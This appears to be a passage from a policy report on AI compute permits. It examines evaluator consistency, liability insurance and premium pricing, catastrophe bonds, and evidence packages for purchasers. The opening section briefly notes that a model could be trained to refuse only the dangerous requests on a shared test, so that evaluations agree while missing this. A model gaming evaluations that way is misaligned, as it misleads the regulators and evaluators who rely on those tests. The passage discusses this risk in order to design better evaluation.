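### When agreement is misleading

Making every evaluator use the same test could make the grades more consistent but less accurate. Developers would know what to train for, and a model that has learned the questions or their format may score better than it would on unfamiliar ones. A developer could also train a model to refuse the particular dangerous requests on the test. The evaluators' results would then match, and none of them would notice that the model had been trained for the test.

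Evaluators can also miss abilities when they all use the same instructions. In the 2024 reading test, the institutes could have agreed more closely by all using the basic British instructions, but they would have missed the additional ability that the American team found. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges this problem and says that evaluators should always score answers in the same way but may need different instructions to get the best performance from different models.

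Relying on one testing organisation would make blind spots harder to find. In Costa's collection of evidence about AI progress, 52 of 71 measurements came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa praises METR for documenting its limitations but points out that the 52 measurements are not independent confirmations, since an error in the shared tasks or scoring could affect them all.

A permit scheme could handle differences between evaluators by combining a common test with a freer one. Every evaluator would run the same core tasks under the same rules, including some questions that the regulator kept secret and replaced regularly. The regulator could use these results to compare developers. Each evaluator would then spend a fixed amount of time and compute trying to draw out dangerous abilities in its own way. If one evaluator drew out a dangerous ability and the result was confirmed, the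 regulator should give that more weight than another evaluator's failure to do so. The regulator would also need to give every developer's evaluators the same amount of time and compute, since more searching tends to find more problems.

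## Can insurers check compliance, and would they agree on a price?

An insurer pays for the harm its policy covers, so it has its own reasons to find out how much compute a developer uses and how well the developer controls its models. The policy here would be liability insurance, which pays people outside a company when the company is legally responsible for harming them. No insurer appears to base such a policy on attested meter readings, so this section first describes an arrangement reconstructed from ordinary insurance practice and the permit proposals.

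### How an insurer checks a customer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the main ways insurers influence the companies they cover. Insurers can refuse cover or demand certain precautions first, charge riskier customers more, monitor customers, and make them pay part of each loss. They can also investigate a claim and refuse to pay if the customer broke the terms of the policy.

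The process usually starts with a questionnaire. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 34 cyber insurance questionnaires that American insurers had filed with state regulators. Cyber insurance covers losses from attacks on computer systems and from some system failures. Together, the questionnaires covered 118 topics, but only one questionnaire asked how much the applicant spent on security, and few asked much about the applicant's technology.

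An insurer that relies on a questionnaire mostly has to take the customer's word. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, give the example of a company that truthfully says it uses multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, but has forgotten to enable it on some old accounts. The evidence behind a permit could help an insurer check some of the answers:

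| Step | What the insurer needs to know | What permit evidence could add | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | How much the developer computes | Attested totals for the past year | The developer has unregistered chips |
| Conditions | Whether the promised safeguards are in place | Signed records of the model and harness in use | Staff ignore rules that no software measures |
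| Monitoring | Whether the risk has changed | A meter alert when a large run starts | The new model has abilities nobody has tested |
| Inspection | Whether the records are true | Repeated tests and physical checks of meters | Inspectors choose the wrong sample |
| Price or refusal | How risky this developer is | The compute total and the evaluator's grade | The grade is wrong |
| Claim | Whether the developer kept to the terms | Signed logs from before the incident | The logs don't show what caused the harm |

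In his July 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Gabriel Weil compares AI cover with the insurance that American employers buy for injuries to their workers. The employer pays a premium based on its estimated payroll, and the insurer adjusts it at the end of the year to match the actual payroll. A compute meter could allow the same adjustment for AI cover. If a developer expects to use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and pays $20 million, but the meter shows 3 × 10²⁶ at the end of the year, it owes another $10 million, assuming the premium is proportional to compute. The developer therefore has a reason to understate its compute to the insurer as well as to the regulator, but the insurer has a reason to check, because it would lose up to $10 million in premium if it missed the extra compute.

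Weil would also have the insurer reassess the developer mid-year after any significant change, such as a new frontier training run, a decision to release a model's parameters, or the discovery of abilities beyond those already evaluated. A meter could report a new training run automatically, but discovering new abilities would require another evaluation.

Whether an insurer physically inspects a customer depends on how much money is at stake. In the data used by *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019), an information company with $40 million in revenue pays $3,630 a year for cyber cover and can get a discount of up to 25% for good security. That discount is worth about $900, which is probably less than a proper security audit would cost, so it can make sense for the insurer to accept the customer's answers and audit them only after a claim. The paper puts the data breach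 rate for such companies at about 1.5% a year, so an insurer with 1,000 of them would need to investigate roughly 15 a year.

A frontier developer's premium could easily pay for an audit before any claim. Waiting for a claim before checking compliance would also be a mistake, because by then the harm has happened, and an insurer that refuses to pay a dishonest developer's claim may leave the victims with nothing. A permit scheme could require the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

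### Making cover a condition of a permit

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that regulators could make financial cover for catastrophes a condition of a developer's licence, as they do for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. Applied to the permit registry and chip licences described earlier, this might work as follows:

1. The regulator sets a minimum amount of cover and the kinds of harm it must include.
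2. The developer buys a policy, and the insurer sends the registry a signed notice of the amount, the dates and the activities covered.
3. The registry checks the notice before it exchanges the developer's permit units for chip licences.
4. If the insurer cancels the policy, it tells the registry, which stops issuing licences after a fixed period of notice.

The last step would give insurers a lot of power, because cancelling a policy could stop a training run halfway through. The notice period would give the developer time to appeal or find another insurer, but the first insurer would have to remain responsible for any harm during that time. After the notice period ended, the developer could still keep computing until it used up the chip licences it already held.

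To run an insurance requirement for permits, the regulator would probably need to know more about AI than Weil suggests. Weil thinks the government could require insurance without much knowledge of AI, by setting the minimum cover and checking that insurers could pay claims, while insurers judged the developers. But a $500 million policy that excludes cyberattacks would meet a simple minimum and leave out one of the main risks. Someone at the regulator would have to read the exclusions and understand which of them matter.

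### Would insurers be stricter than hired auditors?

Weil begins his case for required insurance by arguing that auditors chosen by developers have a conflict of interest. He compares them to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds could look for the agency that would give the most favourable rating. By contrast, an insurer that is lenient and charges too little has to pay the resulting claims, and one that charges too much loses the customer.

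Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed to know whether a new technology would burn down the buildings they covered. American car insurers similarly pay for an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. In Weil's scheme, an AI insurer could hire the same evaluators that developers hire now, but the insurer would lose money if the evaluators were wrong.

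The developer would still choose its insurer, though, and an insurer can profit from leniency for a long time if losses are rare. Suppose the true chance of a large loss is 2% a year, but an insurer assumes 0.5% and wins the customer with a low price. The insurer has an 82% chance of going ten years without such a loss, by which time the managers who set the price may have collected their bonuses and left. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. This should help, although it is hard to tell whether an insurer underestimated a rare risk by mistake or to win business.

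Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would examine developers closely, because most cyber insurers didn't examine their customers closely. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding the cyber insurance market, in the hope that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers instead set prices by a company's revenue and industry. Detailed inspections cost money and annoy customers, who can switch to an insurer that asks fewer questions.

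The filings studied by Romanosky and colleagues support much but not all of this account. Of 69 rate schedules (the tables and rules from which an insurer calculates a price), 39 took account of the customer's answers about security. But other evidence suggests that these answers affected the price much less than the customer's size did. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) found that some insurers charged their largest customers 100 times as much as their smallest, while the discount available for security was 25%.

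These filings date from before 2020, and Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have since improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed to require certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication common. A compute provider could help AI insurers as cloud companies help cyber insurers, since it already knows when a customer starts a large job.

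**Loss data.** The two sides also disagree about how much insurers can learn before they have a history of claims. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff point out that companies often hide incidents, and that the victim of a cyberattack may never know whether AI wrote the malicious software. Even good records can quickly become outdated. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected rise in ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could learn to price visible, frequent risks, such as self-driving car crashes.

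Trout considers the lack of past losses a problem with every new technology, but an easier one to solve with AI than it was with nuclear power, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system and see what happens. Such tests can show how a model behaves, but not how many criminals will use it or how much their victims will lose, so they supply only part of what an insurer needs. Attested meters would supply another part by measuring the amount of activity, which insurers need to calculate a rate of incidents. If there are ten incidents a year both before and after the industry's compute doubles, the rate per unit of compute has halved.

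**Compute and care.** Trout's best reply is that insurance could slow a race between developers even if insurers never learn to tell careful developers from careless ones. Economists distinguish how much of a risky activity someone does from how carefully they do it, such as how many miles a person drives from how cautiously they drive them. A premium based only on size doesn't reward care, but it still charges a company more for doing more.

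In a permit scheme, however, the charge on compute already does that. The meter measures how much the developer does, and the risk multiplier is supposed to reflect how carefully it does it. An insurer that looked only at compute would charge the developer again for how much it does, without checking how carefully it does it. Schwarcz and Wolff's objection therefore weakens the case for using insurance to verify a permit more than the case for using it to discourage risky activity.

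### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can also make customers less careful, because the insurer will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect, which is most likely where companies were taking too little care to begin with.

He finds several reasons why AI developers might take too little care. One is that a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1 billion causes $10 billion of damage, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the other $9 billion, so the accident costs the company no more than one that causes $1 billion of damage. Insurance for the full amount would make the company pay an annual premium that covers the risk victims would otherwise bear. Developers are also racing for customers, and each gains only part of the benefit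 from safety research that its rivals can copy.

Trout expects less benefit from insuring ordinary product failures, because customers already avoid products that harm them. But the people hurt by an AI-assisted attack on a power station may never have bought anything from the developer. He therefore recommends requiring only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though he completed the research before joining and the company didn't fund it.

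The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on that draft, says that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company with no legal duty to compensate victims has little to insure. Fines under California's SB 53 would not be an adequate substitute for liability, because the law caps them at $1 million even for incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage.

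When the law is unclear, lawyers may reduce an insurer's losses more cheaply than safety engineers do. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers whom cyber insurers send after an attack sometimes discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because the victims could use the document in court. This saves the insurer money, but the company doesn't learn how to prevent the next attack. A regulator that relied on insurers to check compliance would not get the information it wanted.

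Trout agrees that this happens. He proposes stronger disclosure rules and, for catastrophes, liability without having to prove negligence, so that hiding evidence of negligence would bring no benefit. His example is the laws from the 1910s that made American employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers then sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery also contributed, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to insurers. A permit could provide similar protection by requiring the developer and its insurer to give the regulator their records of any serious incident.

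### How insurers calculate a premium

A simple formula for the price is:

premium = expected loss + expenses + charge for uncertainty

The expected loss is the average amount the insurer would pay per year over a very long time. For a policy that pays either nothing or its full limit, the expected loss equals the limit multiplied by the annual chance of a full loss. Expenses include inspections, staff and claims handling. The charge for uncertainty pays the insurer for the risk that losses will be worse than it expects, and for keeping money available in case they are.

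Suppose two insurers consider the same developer for a policy with a $500 million limit. They read the same meter records and evaluations. Insurer A estimates a 0.5% annual chance of a full loss, and insurer B estimates 2%. Their expected losses are $2.5 million and $10 million, a fourfold difference. The final prices depend heavily on how they charge for uncertainty:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
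|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Expenses | $1 million | $1 million |
| Premium if both add a fixed $20 million for uncertainty | $23.5 million | $31 million |
| Premium if both add five times the expected loss | $16 million | $61 million |

With the fixed charge, B's price is only about a third higher than A's, although B thinks the developer is four times as dangerous. Similar premiums therefore don't show that insurers agree about the risk. Insurers that do agree could also charge different prices if one has less money available or dislikes uncertainty more. A regulator that wanted to learn from premiums would need each insurer to report its expected loss separately.

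If both insurers charged five times the expected loss for uncertainty, their prices would differ by $45 million, nearly twice the $24 million difference between the best and worst multipliers in the permit example. The developer would then care more about which insurer it chose than about its evaluator's grade.

Experience would take a long time to settle the disagreement. Ten years without a loss would be 95% likely if A were right and 82% likely if B were right, so such a record would be only weak evidence for A. A loss-free record would have to last about 150 years to be ten times as likely under A's estimate as under B's. Five similar developers could together accumulate that record in 30 years, but by then their models would have little in common with today's.

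Gen Re's *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* explains this difficulty with two jars of 20 marbles. One jar contains a single amber marble, so the chance of drawing it is 1 in 20 and anyone can calculate a fair bet. The other jar is made of frosted glass and could contain any number of amber marbles. Gen Re, which insures other insurers, compares the largest AI and cyber losses to the second jar.

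Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide coverage, not the true probability. Insurers covered satellites before there was a history of failed launches, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Trout adds that nuclear insurers estimated the risk surprisingly well. They expected one serious incident in roughly 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be about right, while a government report from around the same time estimated one in 20,000 years.

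The nuclear case is good evidence that people with money at stake can judge a rare risk better than officials. But two serious institutions in that case disagreed by a factor of 50, compared with a factor of four in the invented example. AI insurers may find it harder to do as well, because a developer may replace its best model within months, while a reactor stays much the same for decades.

If insurers and the regulator rely on the same evaluator's report, its mistakes affect both the premium and the multiplier, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. An insurer that paid for its own evaluation, without seeing the first report, would give the regulator a useful second opinion.

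### How much do cyber insurance prices vary?

Cyber insurance offers the best available comparison, because many American insurers have to file their pricing rules with state regulators. Romanosky and colleagues examined 235 sets of these documents and found that 56 explained where the prices came from. Insurers used outside data, their underwriters' experience, prices from other kinds of insurance, competitors' rates and, in some cases, what looked like guesses. One insurer admitted receiving no claims in three years. Another based its expected trend in losses on insurance for people who manage other people's money.

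Insurers commonly copy their competitors' rates, which makes agreement on price less informative. If one insurer makes a mistake and nine others use its rates as a guide, the ten similar prices reflect only that insurer's mistaken judgement.

Woods, Moore and Simpson collected 26 sets of pricing rules filed in California between 2008 and 2018. Most insurers start with a base price and multiply it by factors for the customer's circumstances. In one set, the base price for a shop with $50 million in revenue is $5,225. The shop pays the first $25,000 of each loss itself, which multiplies the price by 0.95. Its other factors are all 1, so the premium is $4,964.

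The base prices varied a great deal:

| Cover | Insurers | Lowest | Average | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims by other people after a cyber incident | 26 | $1,196 | $7,211 | $21,084 | 17.6 |
| The company's own costs after a data breach | 15 | $896 | $4,221 | $16,185 | 18.1 |
| Lost business during a failure | 14 | $437 | $2,304 | $7,782 | 17.8 |
| Ransomware | 14 | $192 | $843 | $1,862 | 9.7 |

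These ranges overstate how much insurers disagreed about risk. The policies didn't cover exactly the same things, the insurers started from different deductibles (the part of each loss the customer pays), and the filings span ten years. Underwriters can also adjust the filed price using multipliers, many of which are discretionary and often range from 0.75 to 1.25, so two underwriters at the same company could reach quite different figures. Even if differences in cover accounted for a factor of four in a 17.6-fold gap, the remaining gap would be more than fourfold. A fourfold difference between two AI insurers would therefore be unsurprising.

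Woods and colleagues also used the prices to estimate the losses each insurer expected. They assumed that each premium equalled the expected loss, which makes the estimates too high because premiums also cover expenses and profit. For the shop, the 26 insurers' prices implied an average loss of about $428,000 a year, but more than half of that came from how one insurer's prices extended to losses between $1 billion and $10 billion.

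No insurer in the sample had priced a $10 billion loss. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer pays the same whether the damage is $51 million or $10 billion, so it has no reason to estimate the difference. Likewise, the premium on the $500 million AI policy could contain useful information about losses up to $500 million, but almost none about whether a developer might cause a catastrophe.

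Insurers can misjudge a whole market as well as individual customers. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) reports that claims on cyber policies sold to medium-sized French companies came to 45% of premiums in 2020, 36% in 2021 and 100% in 2022, which left insurers nothing for expenses that year. Some of this variation was presumably luck, but prices also changed sharply from year to year as insurers revised their views.

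A regulator could test agreement among AI insurers more directly by sending several of them the same meter records, evaluations and policy wording, and asking each for an expected loss without showing it the others' answers. Unlike a comparison of cyber filings, this would remove differences in cover and prevent copying. If the answers still differed fourfold, the regulator would know that the premium was a poor basis for a permit charge.

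### The AI insurance on sale in 2025 and 2026

Insurers already cover some AI failures. Weil reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses caused by chatbot errors. Some cyber policies now cover security failures caused by AI and fraud that uses faked voices or videos. Most of this insurance is for businesses that use AI, and a typical loss would be small compared with the harm a frontier developer might cause.

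Ordinary business insurers have been moving away from covering AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that in January 2026 Verisk published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Most American commercial insurers use Verisk's standard wording. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warned that insurers seemed ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when customers renewed, because they found the risks too broad and obscure to price.

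Trout wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic also couldn't get sufficient insurance, even for lawsuits much smaller than the catastrophes that experts warn about. If a permit required cover that nobody sold, it would amount to a ban. Weil thinks the system is working when a high premium slows a developer down. That is reasonable if the premium is high because the developer is dangerous, but an insurer may also refuse cover because it has too little capital or doesn't understand the technology. A regulator would need to know which reason applied before letting a refusal stop a training run.

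Several start-ups are trying to fill the gap, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and AIUC. AIUC combines insurance with its own standard, AIUC-1, for AI agents that businesses buy and use. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and AIUC's two co-founders, Dattani and Kvist, compares this approach with the fire insurance that encouraged safer building in eighteenth-century Philadelphia.

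AIUC-1 could help an insurer decide what to require of a company that sells a customer-service agent. It is less suited to setting a permit multiplier, which concerns the developer's training runs and the models they produce. The standard's effect would also depend on who pays the claims, because Weil's argument requires the company that judges the risk to lose money when it is wrong. If a start-up sets the standard and arranges the policy but another insurer pays the claims, the start-up is more like a hired auditor, unless its contract makes it share the losses.

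According to the article, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani sits on the board of METR, an evaluator where he was formerly chief operating officer. His experience there is useful to an AI insurer, but if METR evaluated a developer that AIUC insured, a regulator shouldn't count the evaluation and the premium as two independent judgements.

### Who could pay for the largest losses?

Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer sells $5 million policies to 1,000 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of a full loss. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer expects about ten a year and pays around $50 million. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, which has a 1% annual chance of failing everywhere at once. The average is still $50 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion in a year when the model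 fails.

Insurers fear the second situation. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He said they could not price the failure of a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once. The $500 million policy in the example is therefore near the top of what he thought insurers could bear for a single company. By comparison, the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

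**Mutuals and pools.** Trout wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members would pay according to their compute and risk, and would have a reason to watch one another because one member's accident would cost them all money. American nuclear operators insure some of their risks through a mutual and others through a pool run jointly by several insurers. Trout suggests that if developers won't form a mutual, the government could require them to buy insurance and make insurers provide it through a similar pool.

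A mutual with five members wouldn't spread the risk widely, and an accident at one might reduce the value of the other four just as they had to pay for it. Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for rare disasters and values the mutual mainly because its members would monitor one another. However, they would be monitoring competitors and might learn trade secrets. Members might therefore prefer attested meter readings to inspections, since a reading can show a rival's compute without revealing its methods. Members might also set conditions that a new company couldn't meet, so if a permit depended on joining, the regulator would need to hear appeals from companies that the mutual rejected.

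Large companies can avoid outside insurers by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. Google and Microsoft have them. A certificate from a captive would prove little to a permit regulator, because the same company would be taking the risk, judging it and promising to pay. Pure captives would not satisfy Trout's proposed requirement.

**Catastrophe bonds.** These bonds move part of the risk from insurers to investors. Woods and Wolff (2024) include such capital-market products in their history of how companies came to transfer cyber risk. AI Frontiers describes how an AI version could work:

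1. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, with a surcharge if an independent index rates its safety as poor.
3. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the separate company uses the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose some or all of it.
4. If no catastrophe occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

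The article estimates an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount for uncertainty, so the developer would pay 10–14% of the money invested each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350–500 million of cover. That money would definitely be available, unlike money promised by a company that may be bankrupt, but it would cover at most 5% of the losses from another attack like NotPetya. According to the article, the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, which would still cover no more than half of those losses.

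The bond also needs a definition of catastrophe. Relying on a court's award of damages would be accurate but slow. A trigger based on a measurement would be faster, such as the article's example of an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. A secure meter could detect some such events. Neither the developer nor the investors should control the meter, because they would want opposite readings. A false reading could transfer hundreds of millions of dollars.

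Investors may also hesitate because an AI disaster would probably lower the price of technology shares they own, whereas a hurricane has little effect on those shares. The article suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. The risk might be higher, but investors could also stay away because they didn't understand the safety index or trust the trigger.

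**Shared liability and government reinsurance.** Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe. The American Price-Anderson Act does this for nuclear power by collecting money from the operators of all licensed reactors after an accident at any one. For larger losses, the government can act as a reinsurer, an insurer for insurers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, and some construction projects halted because banks wouldn't lend without that coverage. The government agreed to share future losses under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which caps total payments at $100 billion a year.

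An AI scheme could combine these sources in layers. The figures here are invented, for a loss of $20 billion:

| Who pays | Share of the loss |
|---|---|
| The developer responsible | First $100 million |
| Its insurer | Next $500 million |
| A catastrophe bond | Next $400 million |
| Five developers, up to $2 billion each | Next $10 billion |
| The government | Last $9 billion |

The first layer limits moral hazard because the developer always loses some of its own money. The layer shared among developers gives each of them a reason to report a reckless rival. If the government's layer is free, it increases moral hazard, because a developer that expects taxpayers to cover the worst losses has less reason to prevent them. The government could charge for its layer through a surcharge on permits, based on each developer's metered compute and risk multiplier.

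Weil would also let courts award punitive damages after near misses, so that a developer pays for a catastrophe it almost caused. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that ordinary compensation isn't enough because once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, further harm costs the company nothing. Courts could award punitive damages while the developer still had money, but they would need to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been and how much damage it would have done. The government would need the same estimate to price its reinsurance, and it would have no insurer's premium for losses of that size to compare it with.

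## Would purchasers accept the evidence?

Unlike a regulator or an insurer, a purchaser only has to decide whether to buy one product for one job. A permit record could help by showing which model the developer is selling and who tested it, but it couldn't show that the product does the job well. Even if a developer pays for every FLOP, earns the 0.8 multiplier and buys full insurance, its model could miss one tumour in five on a particular hospital's scanner.

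### What each purchaser has to decide

| Purchaser | Decision | What a permit record could add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government department | Whether a service may handle official data | The exact model, its evaluator and whether the permit is valid | How secure the service is with the department's own systems |
| Bank or hospital | Whether the system is good enough for loans or patients, and whether its own regulator will agree | Proof that the evaluator tested the model on offer | Error rates for its own customers or patients |
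| Ordinary business | Whether the product is worth the price | Proof that the supplier serves the model it promised | Quality on the business's own tasks |
| Developer renting compute | Which compute provider to use | Whether the regulator accepts the provider's meter readings | Price, reliability and available capacity |

The most immediate use of the evidence for businesses is probably to confirm which model they are getting. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) points out that companies building on AI services have no cryptographic assurance that the model answering them is the one in the contract. The supplier could switch to a cheaper model or change the hidden instructions that shape its answers, and customers could not reliably tell.

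A developer renting compute needs the meter reading itself, because it will pay for permits based on that reading. It might pay a little more for chips whose readings the regulator accepts without argument.

### The odometer comparison

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple compare today's AI market to the used-car market before cars had odometers. Buyers were reluctant because only sellers knew how worn the cars were. Once sellers could prove the mileage, the market thrived. Ammann and Dalrymple expect trustworthy claims about AI models to similarly encourage people to use the models in high-stakes work.

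Suppose half the cars are lightly used and worth $12,000, the other half are worn out and worth $6,000, and buyers can't tell which is which. A buyer might offer the average, $9,000. Owners of the good cars would refuse, leaving mostly bad cars, so the next buyer would offer less. With a trusted reading, the good cars can sell for $12,000.

This only works if the reading measures something the buyer cares about and can't otherwise see. A model's identity meets both conditions. Its training compute mostly doesn't, because a model with more compute may be more capable, more dangerous or just inefficiently trained, whereas a car with more miles is nearly always worth less. A hospital choosing between two systems that read X-rays wants to know how often each one misses a fracture, and would learn very little from hearing that one took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the other 10²⁶.

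Ammann and Dalrymple don't rely on compute alone, because their proposed hardware would also attest that a model had passed an evaluation. But the value of a passed evaluation, unlike that of a compute measurement, depends on what the evaluator checked.

They give no figures on car sales and no data from AI purchasers, so the comparison explains a mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is. They also say that customers want verification but companies are unlikely to develop it on their own, and they propose a publicly backed three-year research programme costing about $30 million. Both claims could be true, because everyone would benefit from the hardware but no single company has the right mix of skills and incentives to build it. Customers might also like the idea but be unwilling to pay much for it.

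### A package that a purchaser could check

The evidence package described here is a reconstruction. It combines the attestation, evaluation and insurance evidence from earlier proposals with questions that Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends asking about security reports, such as what the report covers, when the testing happened and what has changed since.

| Part | Contents | Mistake it could prevent |
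|---|---|---|
| Summary | Approved uses, risk grade and main known weaknesses, on one page | Buying on the strength of a certificate nobody has read |
| Version | Hashes of the model and its harness | Accepting March's test for April's model |
| Dates | Test date, expiry date and changes that end the package early | Relying on old results |
| Evaluator's limits | Level of access, source of payment and anything left untested | Treating a brief test as a full audit |
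| Proof of cover | Insurer, maximum payment and exclusions | Assuming that the policy pays for any harm |
| Signature | The issuer's signature and a link to a list of withdrawn packages | Accepting a forged or cancelled package |

The package could leave out the compute total. Most purchasers need to know only that the regulator has a valid permit on file, and the developer may regard the exact figure as a trade secret.

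The purchaser's software could check the package like this:

1. It checks the signature against a list of approved issuers.
2. It checks the expiry date and the list of withdrawn packages.
3. It asks the service for a fresh attestation and compares the hashes with those in the package.
4. It compares the intended use with the approved uses and refers any doubt to a person.
5. It repeats these checks regularly for as long as the purchaser uses the service.

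Few hospitals or small businesses could do the third step alone. In the standard terminology Ruiloba Portilla describes, a separate verifier checks the attestation for the relying party. A specialist company could do this for many purchasers, but the developer shouldn't choose that company.

The software also needs evidence in a form it can read. Drawing on 17 years in the American government, where she worked as a healthcare regulator, Morrison (2025) said in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* that companies still submitted test reports as PDFs and that many pasted screenshots into them. She now works for EQTYLab, which sells software that produces signed certificates for AI work. She demonstrated it on a medical imaging model and said it required 10% more computing. That is the seller's own figure, and no purchaser took part in the demonstration.

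The expiry date is hard to set. The American government's cloud security programme, FedRAMP, now requires suppliers to report every quarter and to give notice of significant changes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the programme has also cut the deadline for reporting some security incidents to as little as 15 minutes. An AI package would probably need a similar mix of regular updates and urgent notices. But if a developer changed its harness every week and each change required a new $500,000 evaluation, the evaluations would cost $26 million a year. The evaluator would have to define in advance which changes are minor, or purchasers would get so many alerts that they stopped reading them.

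### Who is liable if the package is wrong?

Purchasers may be liable if the evidence they accept is flawed. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that rely on a flawed security certificate may be liable. A hospital that harms a patient can't expect the patient to sue the evaluator instead.

A contract could let the hospital recover some of the money. It would make sense for the developer to pay if it lied or served a different model, for the evaluator to pay if it tested carelessly, and for the hospital to bear the loss if it used the product for a use the package excluded. But evaluators are small. If one charged $500,000 for an audit and limited its liability to that fee, a purchaser that lost $100 million could recover at most 0.5% of it from the evaluator.

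The developer's insurance might not help either, since the policy might exclude the hospital's use or the insurer might have already paid the full limit to other purchasers. The proof of cover should therefore state whether the limit applies to each purchaser or to all of them together.

### SOC 2 reports that nobody reads

Businesses already use such a package for data security. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well a company protects the data it holds. A Type II report covers how the protections worked over a period, often several months. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* explains that compliance with such standards can decide whether a company wins a contract with a large customer. Compliance usually takes weeks or months, but a start-up called Delve promised it in days. In January 2026, Delve claimed to have more than 1,000 customers.

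In March 2026, an anonymous group published *Delve - Fake Compliance as a Service* (DeepDelver), which accused Delve of inventing records of board meetings and security tests, and of writing auditors' conclusions that audit firms then approved. Delve disputes parts of this account. Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* repeats the group's figures: 493 of 494 leaked reports were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical errors, and all 259 Type II reports claimed there had been no security incidents.

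Cyber Matters treats those 259 clean reports as close to impossible, but how unlikely they are depends on what counts as an incident. At the 1.5% annual breach rate quoted earlier, the chance that all 259 companies would go a year without a breach is about 2%. If 5% of companies had a reportable incident each year, the chance that none of the 259 would have one is less than one in 500,000. The repeated grammatical errors are more damaging, and a large purchaser with several suppliers that used Delve could have noticed them by comparing two reports.

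According to Mondaq, such cases are probably unusual, but organisations may accept SOC 2 reports without checking their scope or method. If purchasers check only that a report exists, suppliers will buy the quickest and cheapest one. The same could happen with AI permits, even if every report is signed. Hardware attestation could prevent some fakery, such as false claims about which software was running, but it cannot confirm that a board meeting took place.

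### FedRAMP and the reuse of evidence

FedRAMP, the U.S. Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, shows how purchasers can share the work of checking. A cloud company goes through one security review, and other agencies can then rely on it instead of starting again. *Cloud Security* (2024), by the government's audit office, GAO, found 300 authorised services in April 2023 and 1,478 uses of those authorisations by 24 large agencies, or about five per service. An Act of Congress gives a figure of more than 2,700 reuses by late 2021, so the two sources must count reuse differently.

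Eight cloud companies told GAO they had each spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million on the review. Agencies that sponsored a service mostly spent between $69,000 and $400,000 on each. These estimates are rough and cover different things. One company's $367,000 covered only its outside assessor, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and new infrastructure.

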